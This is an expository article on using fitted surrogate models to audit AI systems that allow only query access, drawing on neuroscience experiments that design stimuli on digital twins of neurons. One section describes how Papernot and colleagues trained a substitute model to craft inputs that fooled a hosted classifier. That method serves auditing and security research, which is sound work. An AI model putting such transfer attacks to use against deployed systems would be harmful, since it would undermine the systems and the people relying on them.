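# Surrogate models as tools for auditing AI systems with limited access

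## Surrogate models, limited access and the probing loop

A surrogate model is a model that an investigator studies in place of another system, usually because the other system is too expensive to run freely or cannot be inspected directly. Engineers use surrogates of driving systems to reduce the number of simulator runs, and neuroscientists use surrogates of living neurons to design experiments. In AI auditing, a surrogate could help an outsider who can send inputs to an AI system and read its outputs but cannot see what happens in between.

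*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an AI audit as the systematic evaluation of an AI system, its development and its behaviour against criteria set in advance. The system under audit is the *target*. A *surrogate* is a model that the auditor can inspect fully and uses in place of the target for some purpose. A *probe* is an input that the auditor chooses to test a specific guess about the target, for instance that a hiring model marks applicants down for a career break. The *query budget* is the number of inputs that the auditor is able or permitted to send, which is limited by prices, rate limits and deadlines. *ProbeLLM* (2026), a method for diagnosing language models, therefore aims to find as many different recurring kinds of failure as possible within a fixed number of probes.

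### Grades of access

How much an auditor can learn from one query depends on what the system returns. With text-only access, the auditor sees only the reply. The next level of access adds output probabilities, which for a language model are the probabilities of the most likely next tokens (words or word fragments). If a loan model refuses one applicant with 51% probability and another with 99%, the reply is the same both times, and only the probabilities show that the first case was close.

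Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, explain why two such numbers are enough for an exact reading on a yes-or-no question. A language model computes a raw score for every token, exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total. The logarithm of a token's probability is therefore its score minus a constant, and the constant depends on the whole vocabulary, which the auditor does not see. Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels it:

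log P(yes) − log P(no) = score(yes) − score(no)

The difference is the *log-odds*, and it measures how strongly the output favours "yes".

Fine-tuning access goes further by letting the auditor train the target on new data, which can bring out behaviour that ordinary prompting does not. The highest level is access to the weights, the numbers in the model that are set by training. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and then inspecting every component. An auditor with the weights can directly compute most of what a surrogate would supply.

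The labels for these grades vary between authors. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call output probabilities and fine-tuning "grey-box". *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) counts probabilities as black-box and reserves "gray-box" for raw scores, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies "grey-box" to the logs and system prompts of a company that deploys somebody else's model. The broad sense is the most useful for work with surrogates, where *black-box access* means inputs and outputs only, sometimes with output probabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations, though researchers dispute whether it is enough.

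### The loop

Suppose the target is a bank's loan model and the auditor suspects that postcode alone can flip a decision. The auditor works in five steps.

1. Query the target. The auditor sends some thousands of invented applications and records each decision.
2. Fit a surrogate to the recorded decisions. The aim is to reproduce what the bank's model does, including decisions that look wrong. The surrogate can be a neural network or something as plain as a polynomial.
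3. Search the surrogate for applications where a change of postcode reverses the outcome. One way is by gradient: the gradient gives, for every part of the input, how much the output moves when that part changes slightly, so the auditor can adjust an application step by step towards a reversal. The other way is brute force, which means generating millions of applications, scoring them all on the surrogate and keeping the top few hundred.
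4. Test those few hundred on the target. Until this step the auditor has found out nothing new about the bank's model.
5. Refit the surrogate with the new answers and go round again. The wrong predictions are especially useful here, since they fall where the search was looking.

The surrogate thus supplies gradients, unlimited trials and visible internals, which the target does not provide. However, the surrogate's internals may differ from the target's even if their outputs always match. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, point out that many different networks compute exactly the same function. In the most common kind of network, for example, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the outputs unchanged, so no number of queries can tell the two versions apart.

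Surrogates also help when tests are slow to run. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that park a car, drive one or keep a simulated humanoid upright, where a single test can take tens of seconds of simulation. Its surrogate predicts how an episode would unfold from a given starting set-up and gives that set-up a failure score. The method then runs only the most promising set-ups in the simulator. With the same number of simulator runs, it found 22% to 79% more new failures, depending on the task, than the best combination of an earlier surrogate and a search algorithm. However, the surrogate learned from the agents' own training logs, which an outside auditor would seldom have.

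Testing a language model complicates step 4, because the same prompt can produce different replies on different runs, so part of the query budget has to go to repeats. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) notes that a prompt with no failures in a few runs may still fail in later ones, and it ranks such prompts to decide which should get more runs.

### Proposing probes and standing in as evidence

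An auditor can use a surrogate in two ways, which carry very different risks. The auditor can use it only to generate probes and base every conclusion on what the target does at step 4. Or the auditor can use it as evidence in place of the target, for example by measuring bias on the surrogate and reporting the figure as the target's.

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, study the search for good designs in chemistry, materials science and machine learning, where the true evaluation of a candidate is an experiment or a full training run. An audit has much the same structure, with a query to the target as the true evaluation. They prove that if the statistics behind every certified conclusion come from true evaluations alone, the conclusions keep their stated reliability however bad the surrogate is, even if an adversary built it. A bad surrogate can then only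 waste evaluations. They also construct a procedure that treats the surrogate's predictions as measurements. Given two candidates, it certifies the wrong one with probability one, without a single true evaluation, because its confidence comes entirely from the consistency of the surrogate's own predictions.

Ma and Zhao show that even an accurate surrogate may not be safe to trust. A search relies on the surrogate's scores for its top-ranked candidates rather than for average ones, and candidates often reach the top because the surrogate overrates them. If the errors average zero with a typical size of σ, the expected overestimate for the best of N candidates can grow in proportion to √(ln N), up to a limit of 2σ√(ln N). For a million candidates that limit is about 7.4σ, and with independent bell-curve errors the overestimate can be at least 3σ. A search depends on the correct ranking, but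 a surrogate can explain nearly all the variation in the true values and still rank the worst candidate first.

The second use therefore requires a separate check that the surrogate is suitable for it, and that check also takes queries. In *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), a study of fairness audits of language models, a surrogate's estimate of the gap between groups matched the target's gap only after roughly 500 to 750 queries. The auditing method used the surrogate only to keep its queries varied.

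### What a surrogate has to match

A *fitted surrogate* is a model that the auditor trains on the target's own answers. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model built surrogates of clinical risk models using only queries. Their log-odds differed from the originals' by 0.126 on average, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's surrogates. A *stand-in model* is an existing model that has not been trained on the target's answers. It requires no queries to build, but its only connection to the target is whatever the two happen to share. Chlenski and colleagues compared open language models with closed ones and found that models that agree on the answer often disagree on *attribution*, which is how much the output changes when one part of the input is removed. A stand-in could therefore give the same answers as the target and still mislead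 an auditor about the reasons for them.

For fitted surrogates, Jagielski and colleagues separate two standards of success. *Fidelity* is how often the surrogate's output matches the target's, mistakes included, on a stated set of inputs. *Task accuracy* is how often the surrogate gives the right answer, whether or not the target does. With S(x) for the surrogate's label on input x, T(x) for the target's and y for the correct one:

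fidelity = Pr[S(x) = T(x)]

task accuracy = Pr[S(x) = y]

Suppose the target gets 90 of 100 inputs right. A surrogate that gets all 100 right has a task accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of 90%. A second surrogate that gives the same answer as the target on every input, including the ten mistakes, has a task accuracy of 90% and a fidelity of 100%. An auditor looking for the target's mistakes needs the second surrogate, because the first reproduces none of them.

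A surrogate with high fidelity can still be useless for a particular audit, because measured fidelity depends on which inputs are tested. If the target has a fault on 1 input in 10,000 and the surrogate reproduces everything except that fault, its fidelity on random inputs is 99.99%.

### A worked example of search

If a fault affects 1 in 10,000 inputs, an auditor limited to 1,000 random probes has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999^1000) of finding it. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 random probes.

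Now let a surrogate pick the probes, and suppose that 1 pick in 100 makes the target fail. This share is the *hit rate*. The surrogate is wrong about 99 of every 100 picks, which sounds poor, yet the chance of at least one hit in 1,000 probes is 1 − 0.99^1000, or 99.996%. Around 300 probes would already give 95%. (The sums treat the picks as independent. A thousand near-copies of one input would tend to pass or fail together, so the auditor should spread the picks out.)

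But the surrogate may rank the faulty region low, perhaps because none of the inputs it learned from came near the fault. Then all 1,000 picks lie elsewhere and the auditor finds nothing. This result is weaker evidence of a low fault rate than a clean run of random tests. If 1,000 random probes find no faults, a fault rate above 0.3% is unlikely, since it would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The auditor cannot draw the same conclusion about the inputs as a whole from the surrogate's picks, because they are not a random sample.

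In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied an even rarer fault in a real case, the falls of agents trained to keep a simulated humanoid standing. The median agent of the five they tested fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes, more than the training itself had used, for a 95% chance of seeing one fall. They trained a predictor on records from earlier stages of training, when the agents were weaker and fell more often. They then drew a batch of starting positions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new batches until the agent fell. In the median case that took 33 episodes, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing.

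The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient where the failures look nothing alike. They also worry that the predictor may underrate the risk of some starting positions. To guard against this when estimating failure rates, they run random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst doubles the amount of testing needed compared with random testing alone. In the worked example, an auditor who made half the probes random would still have a 4.9% chance of finding the fault if the surrogate were useless, and would lose almost nothing if it were good.

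### Where the idea comes from

Security researchers have used this loop to attack models. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) tried to fool a handwritten-digit classifier that MetaMind hosted online and that returned only labels. They had the classifier label 150 digit images and trained a "substitute" on the results. They then used the substitute's gradients to shift each image in a direction that strongly affected the substitute's output, had the classifier label the new images, and retrained, for six rounds in all. When they altered a set of test digits to mislead the substitute, MetaMind's classifier got 84.24% of them wrong. In a second attempt, which began with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad and ended with 6,400 labelled inputs, the classifier got 78.72% wrong.

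The substitutes were mediocre classifiers, with task accuracies of 81.20% and 67.00%. In a further experiment on traffic signs, a substitute with 60.12% accuracy produced alterations that worked on the target at least as well as those from substitutes with 71.42% accuracy. Papernot and colleagues saw no strong link between a substitute's accuracy and *transfer*, which is when something found on the surrogate also holds on the target. These were small image classifiers from a decade ago, but the result fits the first use of a surrogate well, since a rough copy can generate good probes.

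Neuroscientists also use surrogate models, which they call *digital twins*. These are networks fitted to predict how recorded neurons will respond to new stimuli, and experimenters search them for stimuli worth showing to the animal. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) includes digital twins in a roadmap of eight ways neuroscience might help AI safety. The twins it proposes are all models of brains or whole animals. One hope is that researchers could use a twin to work out what makes animal perception so robust, then build the same property into AI.

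None of the eight proposals is a twin of a closed AI system. In the roadmap's comparison of the two fields' methods, the AI counterpart of searching a twin is directly calculating the strongest stimulus for an artificial neuron, which requires an open network. Mineault and colleagues describe AI researchers as having access to every weight and activation, a luxury that neuroscientists lack. An outside auditor also lacks this access, and in that respect is more like a neuroscientist than like the AI researchers the roadmap describes.

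## Experiments that design stimuli on a fitted model of neurons and test them in the brain

A neuroscientist who wants to know what a visual neuron responds to can show an animal pictures and record the neuron's activity. But there are far more possible pictures than any experiment could show. As Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, allows about 10^3,010 different images. Researchers have traditionally chosen the pictures by hand, so they could find only the preferences they thought to test for. Since 2019, several groups have instead used a fitted model of the neurons to choose the pictures, then shown them to the animal to test the model's predictions.

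### One turn of the loop in mouse visual cortex

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, carried out the whole method, from first recording to final test, in five mice. They recorded neurons in the primary visual cortex, or V1, where the cortex begins to process signals from the eyes. The mice were awake, with their heads held still above a treadmill. The researchers tracked more than 2,000 neurons in each mouse, using a microscope and a protein that glows when a neuron is active.

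On the first day, each mouse saw 5,000 photographs once each and another 100 ten times each. Each photograph stayed on the screen for half a second, followed by a grey screen for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so the 6,000 presentations took about an hour and a half.

Overnight, the team trained a convolutional network, which passes small filters across an image, to predict each neuron's response to each photograph. The network uses the same three main layers for all the neurons, then a small final stage for each neuron that turns the layers' output into a predicted response. Two other components correct for where the mouse is looking and for its running and pupil size, which the team could measure but not control.

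A neuron's response to the same photograph varies from one showing to the next, so even a perfect model could not predict every response exactly. The team used the 100 repeated photographs to estimate the best achievable score. They averaged a neuron's responses to nine showings of a photograph and checked how well that average predicted the tenth. Across all the neurons, the network reached 77.8% of the achievable score, a measure of fidelity that corrects for noise in the neurons' responses.

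### Computing the most exciting input

The *most exciting input* (MEI) for a neuron is the image for which the fitted model predicts the strongest response. Walker and colleagues found it by gradient ascent. They trained four copies of the network from different random starting weights. With r_k(x) for the response that copy k predicts to image x, they started from an image of pure noise and repeated one update:

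x_next = B[ x + L( ¼ · Σ_k ∇r_k(x) ) ]

The update averages ∇r_k(x), the gradient with respect to the image's pixels, over the four copies and adds the result to the image. The filter L damps fine detail in the gradient, and the blur B weakens as the search goes on. Without such smoothing, the search tends to add fine speckle that depends on the starting image. Averaging over the four copies also reduces the speckle.

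The update repeats until the image stops changing. The team then set all the images to the same average brightness and contrast, so that none could do better than the others just by being brighter or having more contrast. Searches that started from different noise images ended at nearly the same MEI, which suggests that they were not getting stuck at local maxima.

Walker and colleagues computed MEIs for 150 neurons in each mouse, chosen from those that responded reliably and that the models predicted well. Over the following days, they found the same neurons by matching three-dimensional scans of the tissue and showed the mouse each MEI 20 times. The correlation between predicted and recorded responses averaged 0.68 over the 750 neurons.

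Each neuron's correlation covers all 150 MEIs for its mouse, 149 of which were designed for other neurons, so it measures how well the model's predictions separate images that excite the neuron from images that do not. The correlation would be the same if the model overestimated every response by 50%. Ma and Zhao showed that a search can lead to such overestimates, and the correlation cannot rule them out. Comparing the recorded responses to an MEI with the recorded responses to other images avoids this problem because it does not use the model's predictions.

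### What the designed images had to beat

Walker and colleagues compared each MEI with four other images, all shown to the same neuron.

| Control image | Neurons tested | Stronger response to the MEI | Significantly stronger to the MEI | Significantly stronger to the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best masked natural image | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
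| The same natural image, unmasked | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The *linear receptive field* is the best image according to a much simpler surrogate. The team made this surrogate by removing the nonlinear steps from the same network, leaving a model that takes a fixed weighted sum of the pixels and passes it through a simple curve. If the MEIs had done no better than this model's images, the deep network would have offered no advantage over a linear fit.

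A *Gabor pattern* is a small patch of blurred stripes, and according to many theories of early vision it is close to what V1 neurons respond to most. The team tried a fine grid of positions, sizes, orientations, stripe widths and phases on the network and took the best pattern for each neuron. For 131 of 150 neurons, the MEI drew a stronger response than the Gabor pattern. The MEIs also looked different from Gabor patterns, with sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. This difference was the main scientific finding, and the team could hardly have reached it by testing variations on stripes.

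The comparison with natural images tests whether designing an image is worth the trouble when plenty of photographs already exist. The team ran 5,000 new photographs through the network, after trimming each to the size and position of the MEI and matching the contrast, and kept the one with the highest predicted response. The MEI drew a stronger response than that photograph from 114 of 150 neurons, but the difference was statistically significant for only 52, and 11 neurons responded significantly more to the photograph. MEIs therefore had a smaller advantage over screened photographs than over stimuli based on theory. The selected photographs also looked very similar to the MEIs, so screening a few thousand images was enough to show roughly what a neuron responds to.

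The experiment used the network's predictions to select the Gabor patterns and photographs as well as the MEIs. If the network underestimated how strongly a photograph would excite a neuron, the mouse might never have seen a photograph that would have worked well. The test shows that gradient ascent found better images than two other searches of the same surrogate, but not that the MEI would excite the neuron more than every one of the 5,000 photographs. The Gabor and natural-image comparisons also all come from one mouse.

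Walker and colleagues ran the loop only once. They suggest that further passes could test images close to the MEI, but they did not refit the network to the neurons' responses to the MEIs, which is step 5 of the auditor's loop. The experiment therefore does not show how much a second round would improve the surrogate. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* later used the same method to study which changes to an image leave a V1 neuron's response unchanged.

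### Monkeys and area V4

In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo published a similar experiment on V4, an area midway along the macaque monkey's visual pathway, in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses the recordings, describes the design. Three monkeys saw 640 grey images, each showing an object such as a face, a car or a fruit at a random size, position and angle against an unrelated natural background. The experimenters showed each image 31 to 51 times and averaged the responses to reduce noise. Even at 31 showings each, 640 images would take almost 20,000 presentations, most of them repeats.

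Walker and colleagues trained their network from scratch on the mouse's responses, whereas the V4 experimenters modelled each recording site using the internal activity of AlexNet, an existing network for classifying photographs. The result is part stand-in model and part fitted surrogate, because its features come from AlexNet and only the link from those features to the neurons comes from the recordings. It therefore has less to learn from the target, which may explain why 640 different images sufficed, but it can represent only what AlexNet's features allow.

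The experimenters then synthesised images that the model predicted would strongly activate chosen sites. Trafton (2019), in the MIT News article *Putting vision models to the test*, reports that they used images to control both individual neurons and populations of neurons. Controlling a population is harder because an image that excites one neuron often excites others with similar preferences. According to *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a review of this kind of closed-loop experiment in V1 and V4, the real neurons' responses matched the predicted firing rates.

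### A model that carries over to new mice and new stimuli

In the Walker experiment, every mouse needed its own 5,000 photographs. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, reduced this requirement by pooling data across animals. They trained the shared part of a network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice watching natural videos. For each new mouse, they froze the shared part and fitted only the components specific to that animal.

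Each model's score was the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by an estimate of the highest correlation that noise allows. Models built on the shared part needed less than 30 minutes of data per mouse to pass a median score of 0.65 on new videos in all four new mice, while models trained from scratch needed more than 60. Much of what a network learns from one mouse evidently holds for another.

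The new mice also saw kinds of stimuli that were absent from all the training data: still photographs, drifting stripes, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and fields of moving dots. This test is important for any surrogate that an experimenter intends to search, because searches tend to leave the range of the training data. On drifting stripes, the models with the shared part passed a median score of 0.55 after training on 16 minutes of the new mouse's responses to natural video, while the models trained from scratch needed over an hour.

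Wang and colleagues then ran classical laboratory measurements on both the real neurons and the model, for about 30,000 neurons in three mice. One measurement was the angle of a moving pattern that a neuron responds to most. The angles found in the neurons and in the model differed by a median of 4 degrees for the 11% of neurons with the strongest preference, and 7 degrees for the 43% that met a looser threshold.

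Because of this agreement, Wang and colleagues propose that researchers measure such properties on the model and save time with the animals for other experiments. Measurements on the model would then replace measurements on the mice as evidence. The team has checked the model against the mice for these properties, which most users of a surrogate cannot do, but the check covers standard patterns that the experimenters picked in advance. They did not search the model for extreme stimuli and show those to the mice, as was done with the MEIs.

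The MICrONS project recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single mouse, then sliced the tissue and mapped its connections with an electron microscope, so nobody can show that mouse another image. Wang and colleagues fitted their model to the recordings. Researchers can still run experiments on the simulated neurons, but they can't test the results on the original ones.

### Sentences that raise or lower the brain's response to language

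People can take part in the same kind of experiment without surgery. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) studied brain areas, mostly in the left half, that respond when a person reads or hears language. They recorded with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity.

Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in the scanner. For each sentence, the team recorded the internal activity of GPT2-XL, a language model, and fitted a linear model to predict the average response of the language areas from this activity. On sentences left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the responses at 0.38, while noise limits the achievable correlation to about 0.56.

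The team searched by brute force, scoring about 1.8 million sentences from nine collections of text and keeping the 250 with the highest predicted response ("drive" sentences) and the 250 with the lowest ("suppress" sentences). Three new participants then read these 500 sentences mixed in with the original 1,000. Responses to the drive sentences were 85.7% higher than to the original sentences, and responses to the suppress sentences were 97.5% lower. The drive sentences include "Turin loves me not, nor will," and the suppress sentences include "We were sitting on the couch."

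Four more people read the sentences in blocks of a single type, a more traditional design. The drive sentences raised the response by 12.9% and the suppress sentences lowered it by 56.6%. The effects went in the same direction in both experiments, but their size depends on how the experimenters present the sentences. The experiments had only three and four participants, so neither set of percentages is precise.

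The surrogate also predicted brain responses to individual sentences moderately well in people it had not been fitted to. The correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.43 across all 1,500 sentences. Tuckute and colleagues estimate that scanner noise and differences between people would limit even a perfect model to 0.62.

Tuckute and colleagues also used the surrogate's gradients to change random sentences step by step, aiming to raise or lower the predicted response, and had two participants read the results. The altered sentences raised the measured response by 57% but failed to lower it. The researchers think the failure was probably because many of the sentences had turned into something like lists of words, which the surrogate had never been trained on. Gradient ascent did better than screening 5,000 photographs in mouse V1, but screening real sentences was the safer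 method in this small text trial, perhaps because somebody had written every candidate.

The extreme sentences also helped to explain the responses, because they gave the team a wider range of responses than a random sample of ordinary text, which contains few sentences at either extreme. The team collected ratings of all the sentences from 3,600 people and found that the language areas responded more strongly to sentences that were improbable, ungrammatical or implausible.

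### Stories written from an explanation

An MEI is an image, so researchers still have to work out which of its features matter. *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024) adds a step that puts the surrogate's prediction into words before testing it. The method has four stages.

1. Three people each listened to 20 hours of stories in an MRI scanner. The team fitted a model to every voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, that predicts its response from the internal activity of a language model.
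2. They ran a large catalogue of phrases of one to three words through each voxel's model and collected the phrases with the highest predicted responses.
3. A language model summarised those phrases in a short explanation, such as "food preparation". It then wrote new sentences on that theme, and the team checked that the voxel's model predicted a strong response to them.
4. A language model wrote stories in which each paragraph concentrated on the explanation for one voxel. The same three people read the stories in the scanner.

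The team tested 17 voxels in each of three people. Of these 51 voxels, 41 responded more to the paragraphs written to activate them than to the rest of the story. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations, while the estimated ceiling for most voxels was between 0.4 and 0.7. Most of the explanations therefore correctly predicted an increase, but the paragraphs achieved perhaps a third to a half of the possible effect. The team also tried several methods that bypass the verbal explanation or steer the language model's internals, but all were less effective.

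A successful paragraph confirms that its theme affects the voxel, but the theme may not be the best description of what the voxel responds to. One explanation was "birthdays", but Antonello and colleagues doubt that any part of the brain is devoted to birthdays and find it more plausible that the voxel responds to something broader, such as social gatherings. An auditor who finds that a loan model rejects applicants from one postcode would likewise find it difficult to say what the model is reacting to.

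The method can also look for differences between targets that seem alike. Three brain areas respond to descriptions of places, and paragraphs written for any one of them also excited the other two. The team then searched the models for explanations that should distinguish the areas, and had new stories written to excite one area while suppressing the others. Location names selectively excited one area and descriptions of unappetising food selectively excited another, but stories based on the third explanation, "spatial positioning and directions", still excited all three.

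Antonello and colleagues examined why the ten voxels did not respond as predicted. They found that the paragraphs had not strayed from their explanations and that the fitted models generally predicted a strong response to the paragraphs. They concluded that most of the failures came from the fitted models themselves, even though every chosen voxel's model predicted new recordings well.

The team fitted two models to each voxel, based on two different language models, and compared how they ranked the phrases. Where the two rankings agreed, the voxel was much more likely to respond as predicted. This check needs no extra queries to the target, because both models are fitted to the same recordings, and an auditor could run it on two surrogates before sending the target any probes.

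### Searching on live neurons

All of these experiments used a fitted model to design stimuli, but Ponce and colleagues searched for stimuli without one. They recorded from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of the visual pathway where many neurons respond to complex things such as faces, and used the recorded responses to guide the search directly.

Their method uses a neural network only to draw pictures. The network had learned from over a million photographs to turn a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture, and it contained no information about the neuron. Each experiment began with 40 pictures of random textures. The monkey saw each picture for a tenth of a second while the team recorded the neuron's response. The team kept the ten best lists of numbers unchanged for the next round and made 30 new ones by combining and randomly altering lists that had done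 well. A session ran for up to 250 rounds over one to three hours, for as long as the monkey was willing to keep its gaze fixed.

In 45 of 46 experiments on six monkeys, the response to the synthetic pictures changed significantly over the session. Average gains per animal ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second. Responses to a fixed set of reference images stayed level or fell slightly, so the gains did not come from a general rise in the neuron's activity. At the end, the team compared each neuron's strongest response to a synthetic picture with its strongest response to a natural one. The two differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the response to the synthetic picture was stronger in 24 of them.

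One recording site responded slightly more strongly to natural images than to the pictures the search produced. It responded most to photographs of a person who looked after the animals every day, dressed in the institution's protective mask and gown. The search had produced pictures that somewhat resembled this person.

In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) tested the same search on units in artificial networks, where they could compare the results with far more images than a monkey could ever see. The search received only the unit's output, with no access to weights or gradients. For the "goldfish" output unit of an image classifier, the highest activation was 30.67 among 10,000 random photographs and 40.55 among more than 1.4 million. With 10,000 queries, the search produced a picture that scored 72.42. Adding noise like that of real neurons made the search less effective, but it still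 beat random photographs for most of the layers tested.

### What a fitted model adds to direct search

These results raise the question of whether the surrogate is worth building. Xiao and Kreiman compare fitted models with direct search in principle. A fitted model, which they call a "substitute" as Papernot and colleagues did, offers unlimited queries and gradients. They say the main advantage of direct search is that it avoids the risk that the model is wrong outside its training data or that its best images fail on the real neuron. They suggest combining the two approaches, but they did not compare them experimentally.

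The win rates from the separate experiments can't show which method works better, because the experiments used different animals, brain areas and comparison images. Walker and colleagues tested their images on V1 neurons in mice, against the best of 5,000 photographs for each neuron. Ponce and colleagues worked on a much later stage of vision in monkeys and compared their images with preselected pictures of faces, body parts, places and drawings. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same neuron at the same time. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* did this for two direct searches, each with its own image-generating network. It ran them in parallel on one neuron and mixed their images at random, so that any change in the recording or in the monkey's attention affected both searches equally. The same arrangement would work with a fitted model in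 place of one of the searches.

A direct search of 250 rounds with 40 pictures each uses 10,000 presentations and yields preferred images for one recording site. Walker and colleagues used 6,000 presentations to fit their network, and then computed MEIs for 150 neurons in each mouse. If each neuron had needed its own session of one to three hours, recording would have taken 150 to 450 hours. For a single neuron, 6,000 presentations plus the later tests are not obviously less work than a direct search. The clearest saving comes from reusing one set of recordings to search for every neuron's preferred images, find control images, and investigate questions the experimenter thinks of later.

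A surrogate also allows searches that would take too long to run on an animal or a person. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* screened more than a million images on digital twins of neurons in monkey V1 and V4 to find those that excite each neuron most and least. Showing a million images at the pace of the mouse experiment, about 0.9 seconds each, would take 250 hours. It would have been just as impractical to show people in a scanner the 1.8 million sentences that Tuckute and colleagues screened.

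Direct search also requires the experimenter to process each round of responses before choosing the next pictures, while the animal waits. With a surrogate, the heavy computation can run overnight. But direct search tests every image on the target, so it can't waste hours refining an image that scores highly only on a faulty model. An auditor with one narrow question and a few thousand queries may be better off searching the target directly. A surrogate makes more sense when the auditor has many questions about the same system.

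### What a test on the brain can establish

The evidence that a neuron responds more to its MEI than to the best Gabor pattern is two sets of recordings from that neuron. Both images came from the network, but the comparison would be just as valid if they had come from elsewhere, so the result holds even if the network is a poor model of the mouse's brain. This is the safe use of a surrogate that Ma and Zhao analysed.

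The test can also show that the model is wrong, which is why a success is informative. The surrogate predicted that the sentences Tuckute and colleagues altered by gradient would lower the response of the language areas. They did not, and only the brain scans revealed the failure.

Some conclusions still depend on the surrogate even when every probe has been tested on the target. One example is the claim that an image is a neuron's "most exciting input". The recordings show that the image excites the neuron more than the other images tested, but only the model supports the claim that no image would excite it more.

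Conclusions from a failed search depend even more on the surrogate. Antonello and colleagues tried to write stories that would excite one of five language regions while suppressing the average of the others, and found none that worked in either of two people. They regard this as strong support for the view that the five regions do the same job. As they acknowledge, the argument requires high confidence that their method would have found such a story if one existed, and the recordings from the failed attempts cannot justify that confidence.

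## Where models of neurons fail, and how far the comparison with AI systems holds

The success rates reported for experiments with MEIs and designed sentences are high, but they come from neurons and brain areas that the models already predicted well. The same research groups have published evidence of where their models fail, and other groups have developed tests that expose errors an ordinary fidelity score misses.

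### The neurons that experimenters leave out

In each mouse, Walker and colleagues tested 150 reliable, well-predicted neurons, at most 7.5% of those they recorded. This choice is sensible because an MEI computed from a bad model reveals little about the neuron. Of the neurons chosen this way, 87% responded more to their MEI than to the best Gabor pattern, but the percentage could be different for V1 neurons as a whole.

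A selection rule can exclude a much larger share of neurons in one brain area than in another. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* screened over a million images on digital twins of monkey neurons. It included only neurons whose average responses to new images correlated above 0.4 with the twin's predictions. In V1, 443 of 453 neurons passed, but in V4 only 205 of 394 did, so the study's conclusions about V4 come from about half of the neurons recorded there. To explain the lower V4 figure, the team suggests that V4 neurons respond to more complex features, that cropping the images removed surroundings that affect the response, and that the models did not account for the previous image.

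Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the digital twin of the MICrONS mouse to show that neurons with similar responses are more likely to be connected. They filtered neurons by reliability and prediction quality, and 3,920 of the 4,811 neurons on the receiving end of the connections passed. They found much the same result when they repeated the main analyses at different levels of prediction quality, which makes it less likely that the selection produced the finding, although the neurons below the threshold remain untested.

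An auditor who reports a surrogate's results only where the surrogate fits well makes the same selection, with worse consequences. Suppose the surrogate of a loan model predicts decisions well for salaried applicants and badly for the self-employed, who are rare in the auditor's records. The bank's model may also have seen few self-employed applicants and treat them erratically, so the auditor could be leaving out the group for which that model is most faulty. It would be better to run extra queries about that group than to drop it.

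### Good at one end of the range and useless at the other

Some neurons, called *sparse*, respond strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest. The dual-feature team tested how well its twins could identify the images that produce each neuron's strongest and weakest responses. For each neuron, the team took the test images with the highest and lowest predicted responses and checked where each ranked among the neuron's recorded responses to 75 images. The twins identified both extremes well for non-sparse neurons. For sparse neurons, they reliably identified a strong stimulus, but the image they predicted would be weakest could rank almost anywhere, as if picked at random.

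The team's explanation is that a sparse neuron's weak responses are all close to its resting level, so there is almost nothing to rank. These neurons had passed the same 0.4 threshold as the others, which should worry an auditor. A few strong responses can produce a good correlation even when the order of all the other responses is meaningless. The auditor should therefore check a surrogate's fidelity in the range the search will use. If the search is for the applications that a bank is least likely to approve, a good overall score does not show that the surrogate is accurate for those applications.

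Even for the strongest stimuli, this test is easier than the search it is meant to support. The twin had to find a good image among 75, while the study's main results concern the top images among 1.2 million, which the monkeys never saw. Ma and Zhao's limit on overestimates rises from about 4.2σ with 75 candidates to about 7.5σ with 1.2 million.

### A fitted parameter and a measured property

The twin that Ding and colleagues used assigns each neuron a position on the screen, which should match the centre of its *receptive field*, the part of the visual field to which the neuron responds. The classical way to find this centre is to flash small dots at many positions and work out which ones precede the neuron's activity. The team did this in a separate set of mice, using a grid of 144 positions for almost an hour. The twin's positions correlated strongly with the classical ones but tended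 to lie closer to the centre of the screen.

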